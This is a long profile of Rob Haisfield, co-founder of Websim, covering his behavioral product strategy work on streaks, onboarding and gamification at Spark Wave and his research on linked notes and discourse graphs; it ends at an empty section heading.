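# Rob Haisfield: from behavioral product design to websim.ai

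## Who is Rob Haisfield, and what jobs came before Websim?

Rob Haisfield is a product designer who co-founded Websim in 2024 with Sean Lee and Max Bittker. The company's software makes up a web page for any address the user types. Before Websim, he mostly consulted for software companies, using behavioral science and game design to work out why people give up on a product and what might keep them. South Park Commons' *Websim*, a company page from a San Francisco fund and community for start-up founders, gives his background as "behavioral product strategy, gamification, and tools for thought." Gamification means using ideas from games in other kinds of products.

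Haisfield had an audience well before Websim. Around 2020 he became a familiar figure among users of Roam Research, a program for taking linked notes, partly through a video tour of his own setup. Trent Fowler wrote in *Scaling Synthesis and tools for thought* (2022) that Haisfield "became famous" through his work with Roam. Fowler was introducing a guest on his own podcast and had reason to be generous, and the fame was limited to people with a strong interest in note-taking software. Websim reached a different audience, and by April 2024 it had gone viral among people who build with AI, according to Latent Space's *WebSim, WorldSim, and The Summer of Simulative AI* (2024), a podcast episode that included a talk by Haisfield.

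All of this work draws on behavioral science, which uses psychology and economics to study how people actually decide and act. The field often studies defaults, the options people end up with by doing nothing. Making organ donation the default should increase the number of donors, but the change has met resistance in some places. Haisfield discussed why with Spencer Greenberg, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast on psychology and ideas, in Clearer Thinking's *User Engagement and Expert Intuition* (2021). His explanation, taken from the paper "Choice Architecture 2.0," is that people read a message into a default. Donating marks someone as virtuous when donors have to sign up, but when everyone is a donor unless they object, it shows only that the person went along with what was expected. Haisfield could not remember which country had pushed back (he guessed Germany or Denmark), so the example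 is useful for showing how he reasons but is weak evidence about organ donation.

Tools for thought are software meant to help people develop and connect ideas, such as linked note-taking programs. In August 2020, Haisfield explained the term to Jorge Arango, host of The Informed Life, a podcast about how people organize information. He said that tools are things one works with, and "I think about things for a living." He wanted to keep everything he took from papers, meetings and lectures in one place, and to have a systematic way to track his thoughts and build on them over time. He had started taking notes for stand-up comedy and later added notes on research papers and client work.

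A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text or code in response to a prompt, the user's written input. Web pages are made of code, so a language model can write a page for a site that does not exist, and Websim depends on this ability. Haisfield's earlier work had little to do with language models and focused on people and the software they found hard to learn.

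### Education and Aloha Social

This account of Haisfield's early career relies on one weak source, me.sh's *Rob Haisfield*, a profile that a machine compiled from other web pages. According to the profile, he studied behavioral economics at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and earned a bachelor's degree. It also lists him as founder and chief executive of a start-up, Aloha Social, from 2017 to 2018. It omits his graduation year, what Aloha Social made, and why it ended.

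Both entries are plausible. In the Clearer Thinking interview, released in June 2021, Haisfield said he was 24 and would turn 25 within a few months. He was therefore about 20 or 21 in 2017, so Aloha Social may well have been a company he worked on during his degree. The degree would also fit the ease with which he discusses defaults, loss aversion and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on intuition, but wide reading would explain that just as well. He mentions neither the university nor the start-up in the interview.

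Haisfield may also have had a link in the same period to the Center for Advanced Hindsight, a behavioral research group at Duke University, a few miles from Chapel Hill. Dan Ariely, a professor of psychology and behavioral economics, founded the center, which worked with companies and other organizations on the decisions people make about health and money. It had 41 employees when Duke Today's *Department Spotlight* (2019) profiled it. The only evidence connecting Haisfield to the center is a hyperlink in the show notes to The Informed Life's *Rob Haisfield on Roam*. The same list includes links to Microsoft's OneNote and the book *Nudge*, so the center may simply have come up in conversation, and the hyperlink is not enough evidence to list it among his jobs.

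### Spark Wave and Influence Insights

Haisfield's work history is better documented from the summer of 2020. The notes to OtiumFM's *Robert Haisfield*, an episode of a podcast then devoted to Roam users, describe him as both the founder of Influence Insights and the behavioral product strategist at Spark Wave, so he held the two positions at the same time. Metacast's *Robert Haisfield* (2020), a podcast directory entry, gives the episode's release date as July 16, 2020.

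Haisfield advised software businesses through his own consulting company, Influence Insights. He also worked on several products for Spark Wave, Greenberg's company, which develops software products, many of them based on psychology. He redesigned the onboarding (the way new users learn the product) for GuidedTrack, a simple programming language for building surveys, experiments and lessons. He also worked on Uplift and Mind Ease, two apps for people who want to feel better, the second aimed at anxiety.

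Sources disagree about when Haisfield's job at Spark Wave ended. The me.sh profile lists it as 2018 to 2020. But the biography published with the Clearer Thinking episode on June 10, 2021, describes the job in the present tense, and in the conversation Haisfield calls GuidedTrack "an app that we're both working on." Podcasts often come out some time after they are recorded, and this one may have too, since Haisfield remarks that a feature still in development might be live by the time anyone heard the episode. If he and Greenberg spoke in late 2020, the profile could be nearly right.

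Still, the interview deserves more weight, because Greenberg ran both the podcast and Spark Wave and would have known whether Haisfield still worked for him when the biography was posted. The work most likely continued into 2021, but there is no reliable end date. Only me.sh gives the starting year, 2018.

The job titles also differ. The me.sh profile lists Haisfield as a "Behavioral Product Manager" at Spark Wave, while both podcasts describe him as a strategist. A product manager usually decides what a team builds and in what order, while a strategist advises, so the difference matters if it is real. He may have moved from one role to the other, but the profile seems unreliable on such points. It lists product strategy consulting as a current project alongside Websim, which looks like text left over from an older page.

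### What a behavioral product strategist does

Companies hire someone with this title when they have trouble with adoption or retention. Adoption means getting people to take up a product and learn it well enough to benefit from it. Failures can be hard to notice, as when a person opens a spreadsheet program, learns to type numbers into the cells, and never discovers formulas. Retention is whether people keep using the product. For example, a man who has meditated with an app every day for months might miss one day, feel that he has failed, and not open it again. The company sees a lost user in both cases, but the causes are different and need different fixes.

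According to his Clearer Thinking biography, Haisfield assumes in his work that people get more value from a tool when they use it in ways that serve their own goals. He told Greenberg that a goal is a gap between where a person is and where they want to be. People come to an app because what they were already doing has not closed that gap. They are therefore likely to struggle at first, and a strategist has to plan for this rather than blame the user.

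The theory behind the job goes back to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that behavior depends on both the person and the person's surroundings. A software company can do little about the person, but it controls nearly everything about the surroundings inside its product, including which options appear first, how much a new user has to take in at once, and what happens after a mistake. Haisfield studies games because a game designer creates the whole world in which players act and the rules that decide whether they get what they want, and so cannot avoid shaping their behavior. He described himself as a specialist in behavioral science who analyzes games, in contrast to a colleague, Javier Velasquez, who approached the same problems from game design.

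Haisfield argued that a consultant cannot rely on a fixed set of techniques. His best example is the mood journal, a feature in which users record how they feel. By the time of the interview, he had worked with three products that had one or were considering adding one. In Uplift, the journal was a small part of an app whose lessons could last an hour, and the team had other things it wanted users to do. In Mind Ease, users answered a couple of questions before and after an exercise to see whether their anxiety had changed, and the whole visit was supposed to take under ten minutes. Copying Uplift's journal into Mind Ease would probably have made Mind Ease worse, because a few extra questions take up much more of a ten-minute visit than of an hour-long lesson.

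By then he had also worked on five onboarding experiences, on retention for a larger number of products, and on three products that used charts of the user's own data as motivation. He valued the variety. Each product put the same theories under different constraints, which taught him where a theory stopped applying. Whenever two apps seemed alike, he stopped to ask exactly what they had in common and then looked for the differences. He connected this to the research of the psychologist Gary Klein, which treats expert intuition as the recognition of patterns built up through experience. Wide reading also helped him sense when something in a product did not fit the theory he knew. It felt wrong to him, and he took that as a signal to slow down and analyze it.

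More use is not always the right goal, though a company that tracks its daily user count could easily miss this. People need a tool like GuidedTrack when they have a survey or a lesson to build, and Haisfield said he couldn't design a habit of checking it every day. He wanted its users to develop an intuition for writing correct code.

It is harder to judge how well any of this worked. Haisfield described his reasoning at length, so the conversation is good evidence of what he was trying to do for clients, but he gave no figures for adoption or retention before and after his changes. The interviewer also headed a company Haisfield worked for, and the two agreed about almost everything.

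### Edge & Node, Tana and Websim

Haisfield is also linked to two more companies in the years between his consulting work and Websim, but the evidence for both is thinner. One is Edge & Node, a software company started by the first developers of The Graph, a system for looking up data stored on blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Neither the South Park Commons biography nor the me.sh profile mentions Edge & Node, so his role and dates there are unclear without a better source.

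Geo, a browser for a public "knowledge graph" (a database of facts joined by links), began as a project at Edge & Node and later split off, according to Developer DAO, a community of blockchain programmers. Its launch announcement (Geo, 2022) described Geo as a separate business under Yaniv Tal, Edge & Node's former chief executive. The project would have suited Haisfield's interest in linked notes, but that interest is the only basis for guessing that he was involved.

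Tana is a note-taking program similar to Roam. In its review of 2022, the company welcomed eight new colleagues by first name, including a "Rob" who is probably Haisfield. The company spent the first half of that year watching new users try the program one at a time, fixing the problems each one had before moving on to the next. It did this hundreds of times before opening the program to a wider public on September 30, 2022. Early testers had told the team that the software was cluttered and overwhelming, and one said that it "makes me feel dumb." Haisfield had spent years working on this kind of adoption problem, but the review does not say who made which changes.

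Websim followed in the spring of 2024, growing out of a one-day hackathon project. That August, Haisfield and Lee appeared on Vaporware's *Rob Haisfield & Sean Lee (Websim)* (2024), where the topics still included Haisfield's years as a behavioral product strategist, along with gamification and tools for thought.

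## How did Haisfield apply behavioral science to software?

In 1936, Kurt Lewin expressed his view of behavior as B = f(P, E), meaning that behavior (B) is a function of the person (P) and the environment (E). The formula is useful for making designers consider both parts and how they combine, not for calculating what a user will do. For example, an error message that drives away a beginner may barely slow down an experienced programmer.

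An app is part of its user's environment, so it affects behavior whether or not its makers intend it to. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Haisfield said the environment presents people with constraints and information. In software, a missing button is a constraint and a number at the top of the screen is information, and someone has to decide on both. Another designer reaches the same conclusion in the essay *The Formula That Changed How I Think About Design*, counting even posters and checkout pages as attempts to get people to do something. The idea is hard to dispute, but a designer can't use it alone to decide which change to make.

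Haisfield learned from his colleague Javier Velasquez that behavioral economists tend to arrange choices so that most people pick a particular option, while game designers try to offer several equally good options that suit different kinds of player. He thought an engaging product needed a balance of the two.

### Failure states and the broken streak

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. Haisfield ranked it among the most important things he had seen in behavior change, because people who think they are bad at something and can't improve won't do it. For example, he would probably turn down a pickup basketball game with skilled players, but he would try an unfamiliar game if it was the kind he generally felt good at.

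Failure threatens this belief, so Haisfield paid a lot of attention to failure states, which are what a product shows and does when a user misses a goal or makes an error. He called them the "lowest-hanging fruit" for retention. Many products do little to prepare for users failing. A good failure state gives the user a reason to try again and makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. Haisfield's friend Elliot Hedman, who makes learning games for children, found that players often gave up soon after a mistake. Hedman started giving them tips, which helped, but some children disliked being told what to do. Tips phrased as questions worked best, and Haisfield thought this was because the children still worked out the answer themselves.

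His favorite example of a bad failure state was the streak counter, which shows how many days in a row someone has used an app. Streaks rely on loss aversion (people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it) and the endowment effect (people value a thing more once they own it). A woman who has meditated for 80 days in a row has a lot to protect, so the counter gives her a strong reason to open the app. If she then misses a day, the counter goes back to zero, as if she had never started, even though she has meditated on 80 of the last 81 days. She no longer has a streak to protect, so she loses that reason to open the app just when she needs it.

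A health bar would make a missed day less discouraging. If the bar runs from 0 to 100 and drops ten points for a missed day, she opens the app and sees 90. She still has most of what she built, and a few more sessions will refill the bar. The drawback is that she may decide that skipping a day now and then hardly matters.

Haisfield preferred the approach in the video game Hollow Knight. A player who dies returns to an earlier point on the map and loses any unspent money, but can recover it by fighting back to where they died. A meditation app could copy this by keeping the 80 on the screen in gray and restoring it if she meditates on three days within the next week. Missing a day would then give her a short task with an obvious reward. Greenberg liked the game's approach because the loss hurts enough that players try to avoid it, but doesn't demoralize them. In the app, someone who is ill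 all week would still lose the streak.

The app could also compare her with her past record, for example by showing 27 days of meditation this month against 24 last month. One missed day hardly changes that comparison. It works less well for someone whose practice is declining. Comparing her new one-day streak with her old record of 80 days might also discourage her as much as the zero.

Haisfield had no test results for any of this, and even Hollow Knight loses players. Chris Stair, the lead designer of another game in the same genre, quit after a single death, according to GamesRadar's *Dev behind one of 2024's best Metroidvanias rage-quit Hollow Knight at first*. He later came back and played for over 200 hours, but the chance to recover what he had lost evidently wasn't enough to keep him the first time. Some commercial evidence points the other way. The diet app Lifesum started allowing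 an occasional "cheat meal," such as a pizza, and SmartCompany, an Australian business news site, credits the feature with nearly doubling the app's take-up. Without a comparison group, though, it is hard to know how much of the growth came from the cheat meals.

Other designers try to make a missed day less likely. Smashing Magazine's *Designing A Streak System* (2026) recommends reminders and a daily task small enough for people to manage on their worst days. The language app Duolingo, for instance, requires one completed lesson. This probably saves many streaks, but someone will eventually miss a day, and the app has to show them something when they do.

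### GuidedTrack and the feedback loop

Haisfield's work for Spark Wave on GuidedTrack, a simple programming language, dealt with a more frequent kind of failure. Many GuidedTrack users have never programmed, and they will sometimes write code that doesn't work. Haisfield had similar trouble himself. He said that when he had to run someone else's code by typing commands into a terminal, it worked on the first try in maybe 5 percent of cases. He wanted new users to feel capable within about the first ten minutes, and Greenberg added that this takes a series of small wins.

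Users could break a rule of the language and get an error message, or they could write valid code that did something they hadn't expected. The second kind of mistake is often harder to fix because nothing on the screen points to it. For example, a researcher's survey might ask everyone how many cigarettes they smoke when it should ask only smokers. In the old editor, she would write her code, click Preview, and answer the opening questions until she reached the faulty page. Then she would guess which line was wrong, change it, and run the survey again to check. Greenberg gave three minutes as an example of how long one round might take.

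This cycle of acting, seeing the result and adjusting the next action is a feedback loop. The team shortened it by putting the code on the left of the screen and the running program on the right. The feature was still in development when Haisfield and Greenberg spoke, and GuidedTrack's *Feature update* later announced it as the Split view. The editor highlights the lines that have run on the current page and loads any change right away. The researcher can now see which lines produced the unwanted question, edit one, and watch the question disappear. Haisfield said that a failure this easy to fix "doesn't even really feel like as much of a failure."

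He also drew a general rule from the feature that he could try on other products: make the link between an action and its outcome as clear as possible by closing the time gap between them. This habit of generalizing is one reason his ideas carry over from one product to another, though he still has to test whether the rule holds for each new product.

GuidedTrack already had a toolbar before Haisfield worked on the onboarding. It lists the commands in the language, so a user who doesn't know that GuidedTrack can ask a multiple-choice question may come across the option there. Clicking the option opens a form, and once the user fills it in, GuidedTrack writes the code. Users who already know what they want can use a search bar, which the team was adding around the time of the interview. According to GuidedTrack's *Feature Update* on the search bar, typing "age" brings up a ready-made question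 about age that the user can insert into a program.

Haisfield compared the toolbar to dumping Legos on the floor to see what is available, and credited the comparison to Bret Victor, a designer of programming tools. Victor (2012) argued in *Learnable Programming* that children spread out the parts of a construction kit partly because seeing the parts gives them ideas. A child building a car might notice a wide flat piece and decide to give the car wings. For the same reason, Victor wanted programming tools to display the available functions next to the code.

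The essay gives less support to the live preview. Victor was responding to Khan Academy, whose online programming lessons updated the output as the learner typed, and complained that "live coding, as a standalone feature, misses the point." He compared it to a cooking show that cuts from the raw ingredients straight to a finished soufflé. He thought learners need to see the steps in between, including which line runs when and how the values in the program change. GuidedTrack's highlighting partly meets this need by showing which lines have run, but the announcement doesn't describe any display of the changing values. Victor thought such a display mattered more than live coding or "badges or points or ultra-points."

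In its announcement, GuidedTrack says it hopes Split view will "significantly improve" editing but gives no usage figures. No before-and-after numbers for this or any of Haisfield's other redesigns appear to be public. The case for the live preview therefore rests on good reasoning and the common experience that a mistake is easier to fix when you can see what caused it.

### Upfront and continuous onboarding

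Most products give new users a short tutorial and no further teaching, which Haisfield called upfront onboarding. He thought this was too little for a powerful tool, because onboarding succeeds only when people know all the ways the product can be useful to them. Someone who somehow learned every feature of Excel in 20 minutes would not yet be able to imagine everything they could do with it. He used the term continuous onboarding for learning to use a product better for as long as one uses it.

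Teaching users without annoying them is difficult. Greenberg pointed out that most people don't want an hour's introduction in which they build nothing real, and that nobody wants another Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted users of Microsoft Office. He praised Superhuman, an email program that shows small hints about faster ways to do what the user is already doing. Friedrich Rincon, who worked on Superhuman, had told Haisfield that whenever the team came up with a new feature, it also had to come up with a way for users to discover and learn it.

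In GuidedTrack, the toolbar, error messages, help documents and live preview all contributed to continuous onboarding. A mistake is a good moment to teach because the user has just found out what they don't know and has a reason to care. But Haisfield doubted that software could always recognize what a person was trying to do, and he thought expert users were better at it. He criticized the database and note-taking programs Notion and Airtable for relying on short tutorials, then corrected himself, acknowledging that both had active online communities where users taught each other, so in practice their onboarding lasted much longer.

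### Gamification beyond points and badges

Haisfield had a low opinion of most gamification. He called the usual mix of points, badges and leaderboards the "foursquare genre," after Foursquare, an app that rewarded people for checking in at places such as bars and shops. He said designers who relied on it were often a little too old to know which parts of modern games mattered, because they had grown up on Pac-Man and then stopped playing. He compared them to parents who see a child playing a video game and wonder why the child is addicted, when the child is trying to get good enough to beat the boss.

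Greenberg's objection to points was simpler. He argued that they motivate people only when they stand for something those people already care about. You wouldn't push a button all day to raise a number on your desk, but you might if each push put a dollar in your bank account. Haisfield agreed. He liked the weekly email from the writing assistant Grammarly, which compares a user's productivity, grammar and vocabulary with other people's, because a disappointing grammar score gave him something to improve. But he thought users would start to ignore the score if the email didn't also tell them how to raise it.

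Games also offer ways to match a task to a player's skill. Resident Evil sends more and stronger zombies at people who are playing well and makes an area easier for those who keep dying. Players may feel punished for success. Haisfield preferred Sonic the Hedgehog, in which anyone can finish a level slowly but a high score requires speed and fancy tricks, so players choose their own difficulty.

Haisfield hoped to develop other genres of gamification over his career, and his most detailed suggestion was based on roguelikes. In these games, a player who fails to get through a series of obstacles starts again from the beginning, with the obstacles in a new order. Haisfield imagined a similar drill for GuidedTrack, in which users would have 10 or 15 seconds to fix a piece of faulty code before moving on to another. A wrong answer would send them back to the start. He said the idea was speculative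 and that the team probably wouldn't build it.

Haisfield's proposed game resets constantly, but each reset takes less from the player than the streak counter's reset, which he disliked. A roguelike player expects to fail, loses a fairly short run, and keeps the skill gained from it, while the meditator loses a record that took 80 days to build and gets no practice in return. Even so, the drill would suit people who already had some confidence, because a beginner who needs early wins could take repeated failure as proof that they can't learn to program.

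The research on gamification partly supports Haisfield. In *The Power and Pitfalls of Gamification*, Katy Milkman (2021) wrote that gamification had hardly any science behind it when technology companies first adopted it. She interprets the newer evidence to mean that gamifying achievements makes sense when an app promotes goals that people are "intrinsically eager to reach." This is close to Haisfield's view that game mechanics should show people their progress toward something they already want.

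Better-designed rewards may still not produce a habit. *Gamification of Behavior Change* describes an experiment in which participants reported stronger habits after the program than before it, but those who received an optimized form of gamification gained no more than those in the baseline condition or those who got reminders and feedback. Haisfield could reply that the result concerns only one kind of gamification, but he would then need evidence that another kind works better.

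### What the habit studies found

The closest test of related ideas came from Greenberg's circle, about 18 months before the interview came out. In *Want to form some new daily habits?*, Gregory Lopez (2019) reported an experiment in which 477 people tried to pick up a daily habit, such as reading or stretching, over four weeks. Lopez doesn't credit Haisfield with any part in it. Some participants got no special help, some learned an established planning method, and others used five techniques from a list of 22, either chosen themselves or assigned at random. They reported in three surveys how often they had practiced the habit.

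One technique, habit reflection, did much better than the rest. People using it remember a habit they successfully formed, work out what helped, and apply the same methods to the new one. They practiced on 0.70 more days a week than the control group, after adjustment for the other techniques they used. Their odds of feeling that they were meeting their goal were 2.3 times as high.

Several ideas close to Haisfield's had no detectable effect. These were planning how to recover from a lapse, listing reasons why one would succeed (a self-efficacy exercise), planning a change to one's surroundings (Lewin's E), and recalling a past success just to increase motivation. This hints that habit reflection works by giving people a method they can reuse, and that confidence alone does less, although Lopez did not compare the two directly.

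These results don't refute Haisfield. A person who writes a recovery plan in the first week may have forgotten it by the third, while a well-designed app responds at the moment of failure. The study could also easily have missed an effect of less than half a day a week, because each technique had only about 140 survey responses from people who were assigned techniques at random. Many people dropped out, and only 316 completed all three surveys. But 17 of the 22 techniques showed no clear benefit, though most must have sounded sensible to the people who chose them, which is a good reason to want figures for Haisfield's redesigns too.

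A later trial tested the five most promising techniques as a package. Sadurska (2022) reported in *Does a simple tool cause people to create habits more reliably?* that 404 people were randomly assigned to a program containing all five or a similar-looking program with none. Over eight weeks, the first group practiced on 4.15 days a week and the second on 3.54. The gap was 1.35 days in the first week but only 0.11 by the eighth. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from habit reflection, but it shows that a difference in the first week may be a poor guide to the second month. App makers could misjudge long-term retention from early figures in the same way.

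### When a streak works too well

Greenberg raised a different problem with Snapchat, a messaging app that counts how many days in a row two friends have been in touch. He had heard of teenagers who kept up streaks with dozens of friends. If their parents grounded them, they begged to keep the streaks going or asked the parents to do it for them. Snapchat's streaks get people to use the app, but Greenberg questioned whether they are good for those people.

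Haisfield agreed that this was a problem and blamed the severity of the failure. Two friends see a long streak as a sign that their relationship is strong, so a zero can look as if one of them has stopped caring. A gentler failure state would probably spare teenagers some distress, but it addresses only part of Greenberg's objection, because someone with 50 recoverable streaks still has 50 friends to message every day.

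In his remarks on gamification, Haisfield says a game mechanic should help users succeed at something they want. A meditation streak meets this standard if the user wants to meditate every day. A Snapchat streak meets it only if the friends want to talk every day. A teenager who sends a message just to keep the number from falling to zero is mostly avoiding a penalty the app created.

Whether a company can afford to follow this standard depends partly on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more when people open its app more often, so a streak that lets them take a day off may reduce its revenue. A company that charges for a survey tool has less reason to mind if customers build their survey and leave, though a subscription business can profit from people who keep paying for something they no longer use. Haisfield admired Fortnite, a free online game that gives every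 player access to the same weapons and charges only for extras, such as costumes and dance moves, that don't help players win. He liked that these extras let people express their individuality, but their sales also depend on players caring how they look to one another, and a similar concern leads teenagers to keep up their Snapchat streaks.

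## What did Haisfield contribute to tools for thought?

Haisfield believed that people learn a complicated program better from expert users than from the program itself, and he became one for Roam Research. He showed other people how he took notes, published some of his notes, and thought about how a stranger would find things in them. He later helped study the harder problem of how several people can build on one another's notes.

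### How Roam works and how he used it

Roam is an outliner, so everything a user types goes into a bullet point, called a block, which can be nested under other blocks. Putting double square brackets around a phrase turns it into a link to a page of that name. That page lists every block that mentions it, so users can follow links in both directions. They can also link to a single block. Joel Chan, a University of Maryland researcher who later worked with Haisfield, contrasted this with Obsidian, a similar program that links whole files. He made the comparison in a 2022 chat message archived on Synthesis Infrastructures' *Roam Discourse Graph extension*.

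Suppose a consultant writes "quit after the second error message" in her notes on a customer interview and links the remark to a page about onboarding. Months later she opens that page and finds the remark listed with her notes on research papers and other clients. If the list has 200 blocks, she can filter it to show only those that also mention self-efficacy. She can also write a query, a search that collects matching blocks from all her notes.

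Haisfield liked leaving much of the organizing until later. He told The Informed Life that someone who writes with the relations between blocks in mind can use queries to "do a lot of this work in hindsight." He also said that Roam took far less work than other apps. He had kept his research in Notion and Bear before Roam, according to *Gamification, Behavior Design and Exploratory Search*, OtiumFM's notes to his July 2020 interview.

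He also moved from organizing notes by keyword to writing "evergreen notes," researcher Andy Matuschak's term for notes that each develop one idea and that the writer keeps improving. The approach suits a consultant with many clients, because a note on why quick feedback makes errors less discouraging is more likely to help with the next client than minutes from one client's meeting.

### Notes for other people to read

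Haisfield put a collection of his Roam notes online and recorded a video tour of how he worked. Both 2020 podcasts linked to the tour. The tour was a form of continuous onboarding, because people who already had Roam could watch an experienced user use its features and copy what suited them.

The public notes were harder to use because readers had no memory of writing them, and Roam did little to help. On Roam's accessibility to people who didn't use it, the OtiumFM episode notes read, "there's none." Haisfield also had to express ideas more clearly when publishing so that someone else could follow them.

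His advice covered entry points and pruning. An entry point is a page where a particular kind of reader can begin. A founder who is losing customers might start from a page on retention, while a game designer might start from one on failure in games, and both could end up at the same note about Hollow Knight. Pruning means tidying the collection and removing what no longer helps, so that readers and the author meet fewer dead ends.

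Haisfield needed less guidance than most readers. "I love getting lost," he said about exploring hypertext, text that readers navigate through links. He and his host also explored Matuschak's public notes, where each link opens a new note beside the last and the reader's path stays on the screen. A reader with a deadline may enjoy getting lost less, and Haisfield had tried to sort out this difference between readers in his work for Spark Wave.

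### Three kinds of search

He had started a project there on how people look for information before he switched to GuidedTrack. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he divided this behavior into three kinds.

In focused search, people know exactly what they want and where to find it. Someone who remembers saving the paper "Choice Architecture 2.0" can type its title into a search bar. In exploratory search, people know roughly what they want but not where it is. Haisfield's example was a GuidedTrack user who wants people to interact with a program in some way and looks through the commands in the toolbar's interaction section until the right one turns up. In exploratory browsing, people have no particular target and want to learn what is there. A new user might read through the whole toolbar, or a visitor to a public notebook might follow one link after another.

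The distinction helps explain why entry points matter. A search bar works well for the owner of a notebook, who knows what the notes cover and how they are worded. A visitor knows neither and usually has to explore first. A better search bar would therefore do little for the visitor, though the owner might see it as an obvious improvement. The categories are a way to think through a design, and Haisfield offered no measurements of how often people search in each way. One person can also go through all three within a few minutes.

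### The Scaling Synthesis project

Synthesis means combining ideas and evidence from many sources into a new whole, such as a theory or a plan. In Scaling Synthesis, Haisfield, Chan and Brendan Langen asked how to spread this work across many people. They interviewed people about how they synthesize ideas and published their conclusions as a notebook of linked notes. A copy is on the Agora of Flancia, a site that brings together many people's public notebooks. Its image files are dated from September 2021 to May 2022, and Haisfield was still discussing the project when Fowler interviewed him in November 2022.

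It is less clear who paid for Scaling Synthesis. Hypothesis' *From Users to (Sense)Maker*, a page of saved web annotations, includes a notice of $50,000 in seed funding from Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralized web technology. The notice is apparently Chan's and concerns "sustainable infrastructures for knowledge synthesis," which fits the project but doesn't name it. The Sloan Foundation (2022) also granted $99,999 for Chan to document how people use tools for thought, but that looks like separate work.

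The project's main finding was that people struggle to combine ideas with others who don't share their context. Shared context includes background knowledge of the field, an understanding of the goal, and compatible ways of working. In *Synthesis is hard to do with people who don’t share context*, Chan, Haisfield and Langen reported that surprisingly few of the people they interviewed had any experience of shared synthesis. Most preferred to develop early ideas alone or with one trusted companion, mainly because it was faster. Two people who know the same field can skip the basics and jump between ideas, but they have to stop and explain things to a newcomer.

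One participant, B1, had worked on a knowledge graph with people new to the subject. The group divided up ten sources. B1 took notes only on what mattered to the project, while the others summarized their sources from beginning to end because they didn't know which questions the project was meant to answer and so couldn't tell what was relevant. Dividing the reading had saved B1 little work if he still had to pick the useful parts out of the summaries.

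Participants who involved other people usually asked them for feedback on a nearly finished idea. One participant, B5, prepared a short pitch and looked for a "gateway analogy" to present the idea in terms the listener already knew. R16 worked mostly through conversation and found that explaining a thought to someone else made it clearer to her. Both methods let people contribute without first reading everything the participant had read.

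Chan and colleagues suggested that a tool could either connect people who already share context, for example by finding others who write about similar concepts, or help newcomers catch up. More ambitiously, they proposed software that would work out what readers already know from what they have read, written and commented on, and show them several routes through the notes to the page they want to understand. Experts would still have to write down the basics they usually skip to save time.

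The interviews are decent evidence that people find shared synthesis difficult, but weaker evidence that the proposed software would help, since nobody in the study tried it. B1's trouble might also have had a simpler fix, such as a half-hour explanation of the project before anyone started reading.

### Building a discourse graph

The team hoped that discourse graphs would make this kind of work faster. A discourse graph is a network of notes in which questions, claims and evidence are separate items, joined by links such as "supports" or "opposes." The notebook partly follows this format, with "Q" before the titles of questions and "C" before claims.

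Haisfield's consulting work suggests a good test. A designer planning the onboarding for a spreadsheet program has customer interviews, research papers and client emails, and they conflict. With invented evidence, part of her discourse graph might look like this:

- Question: When should the program teach its advanced features?
  - Claim A: It should teach them in a long tutorial before the user starts work.
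    - Supports: In an interview, a customer says she left because she never discovered formulas.
    - Opposes: The client's emails show that many people quit halfway through the current tutorial.
  - Claim B: It should introduce each feature when the user first needs it.
    - Supports: In a published experiment, people remembered instructions better when they used them right away.
    - Opposes: In another interview, a customer complains that hints kept interrupting her.

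This layout makes the evidence easier to question. The first customer needed to learn about formulas, but a well-timed hint would have helped her as much as a tutorial, so her interview also supports Claim B. The designer can add that link without copying the note. She can also attach details to each item, such as how many people took part in the experiment, so that a colleague can judge how much weight to give it.

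An ordinary folder would hold the same interviews, papers and emails, but a colleague would have to read them all to learn why the designer rejected the long tutorial. The graph gives the colleague some of the context that B1's collaborators lacked. But somebody has to break up each document and decide what supports what, and the colleague still has to understand the graph's vocabulary. One of the notebook's claims is that people can't take part in a discourse graph without it.

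### Tana and Flashback

Haisfield probably joined the note-taking company Tana in 2022. Tana had to make linked notes manageable for newcomers, but no public account specifies which parts of that work he did. In 2026, Tana launched a new product for teams working with AI and renamed its existing program Tana Outliner.

Flashback was Haisfield's own project. The machine-written profile on me.sh describes it as a product in development that automatically brings up relevant notes from different apps to help people develop their ideas over time. The profile is undated, and there is no sign that he released Flashback.

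The idea follows closely from Scaling Synthesis. One of the notebook's titles is "People don't intentionally review old notes." Another calls "ambient review" a rich area for design, presumably meaning review that happens during other work. A program like Flashback could show the onboarding designer last year's interview while she writes an email on the same subject. It would have to choose well, because a stream of irrelevant notes would annoy her as much as Clippy did.

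### The work of keeping notes

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI and psychology, thinks the movement has mostly failed. In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure*, Branwen argues that users "do a lot of work for the tools, rather than vice-versa." They have to type in the notes, link them, fix broken references and keep everything up to date, and they still have to do all the thinking themselves. For most people, Branwen writes, the result is about as useful as itemized grocery receipts from five years ago.

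Branwen also saw little new in Roam. Wikipedia had used double square brackets for links long before, and it already listed the pages that link to each article.

The essay allows that a historian or a prolific author may use enough old references, even decades later, to make storing them worthwhile. Haisfield may have been another exception, since he returned to the same theories for client after client. His enthusiasm for Roam is therefore poor evidence that it would help someone who rarely writes or does research.

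Branwen offers no survey of users, but Platformer's *Why note-taking apps don't make us smarter* describes a similar experience. Its writer revisited linked notes a few times a week and waited for insights that never came. The hope that Roam would help produce new ideas "fizzled completely." This is one person's account, and the article also considers whether the software was to blame.

Haisfield and his colleagues had recorded many of the same problems. Titles in the Agora of Flancia copy of their notebook include "It takes too much work to create structure" and "Adding structure later feels like a chore." The second complicates Haisfield's earlier praise of Roam, since he had liked being able to add structure later. Adding it early has a drawback too, according to another title: people who think too hard about structure before writing a note forget what they were going to write.

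In his part of ToolsForThoughtRocks' *Scaling Synthesis*, the notes from a community meetup, Haisfield adds that even automatic suggestions can interrupt a writer, who has to stop and consider them. He also warns against too much structure, because people often can't predict which notes they will need. They may spend an afternoon labeling 50 notes and use only three.

The team's answer was incremental formalization, in which people write freely first and add structure in small steps as it becomes useful. The onboarding designer might begin with a page of rough notes, mark one line as a claim when she starts to doubt it, and link the evidence only when she has to defend a decision. This would spare her most of the labeling. She would still have to notice which notes were worth labeling, and many people would never reread their notes to do that.

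Branwen would rather start again with software in which language models do as much of the work as possible, such as suggesting connections and corrections that the user approves in batches. Haisfield's team had also asked whether good enough language processing would remove the need for a structured way of entering notes, but left the question open. A language model could probably have labeled the evidence in the onboarding example. But it would have needed information about the project's purpose, as B1's collaborators did, and somebody would still have had to supply that.

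### What became of discourse graphs

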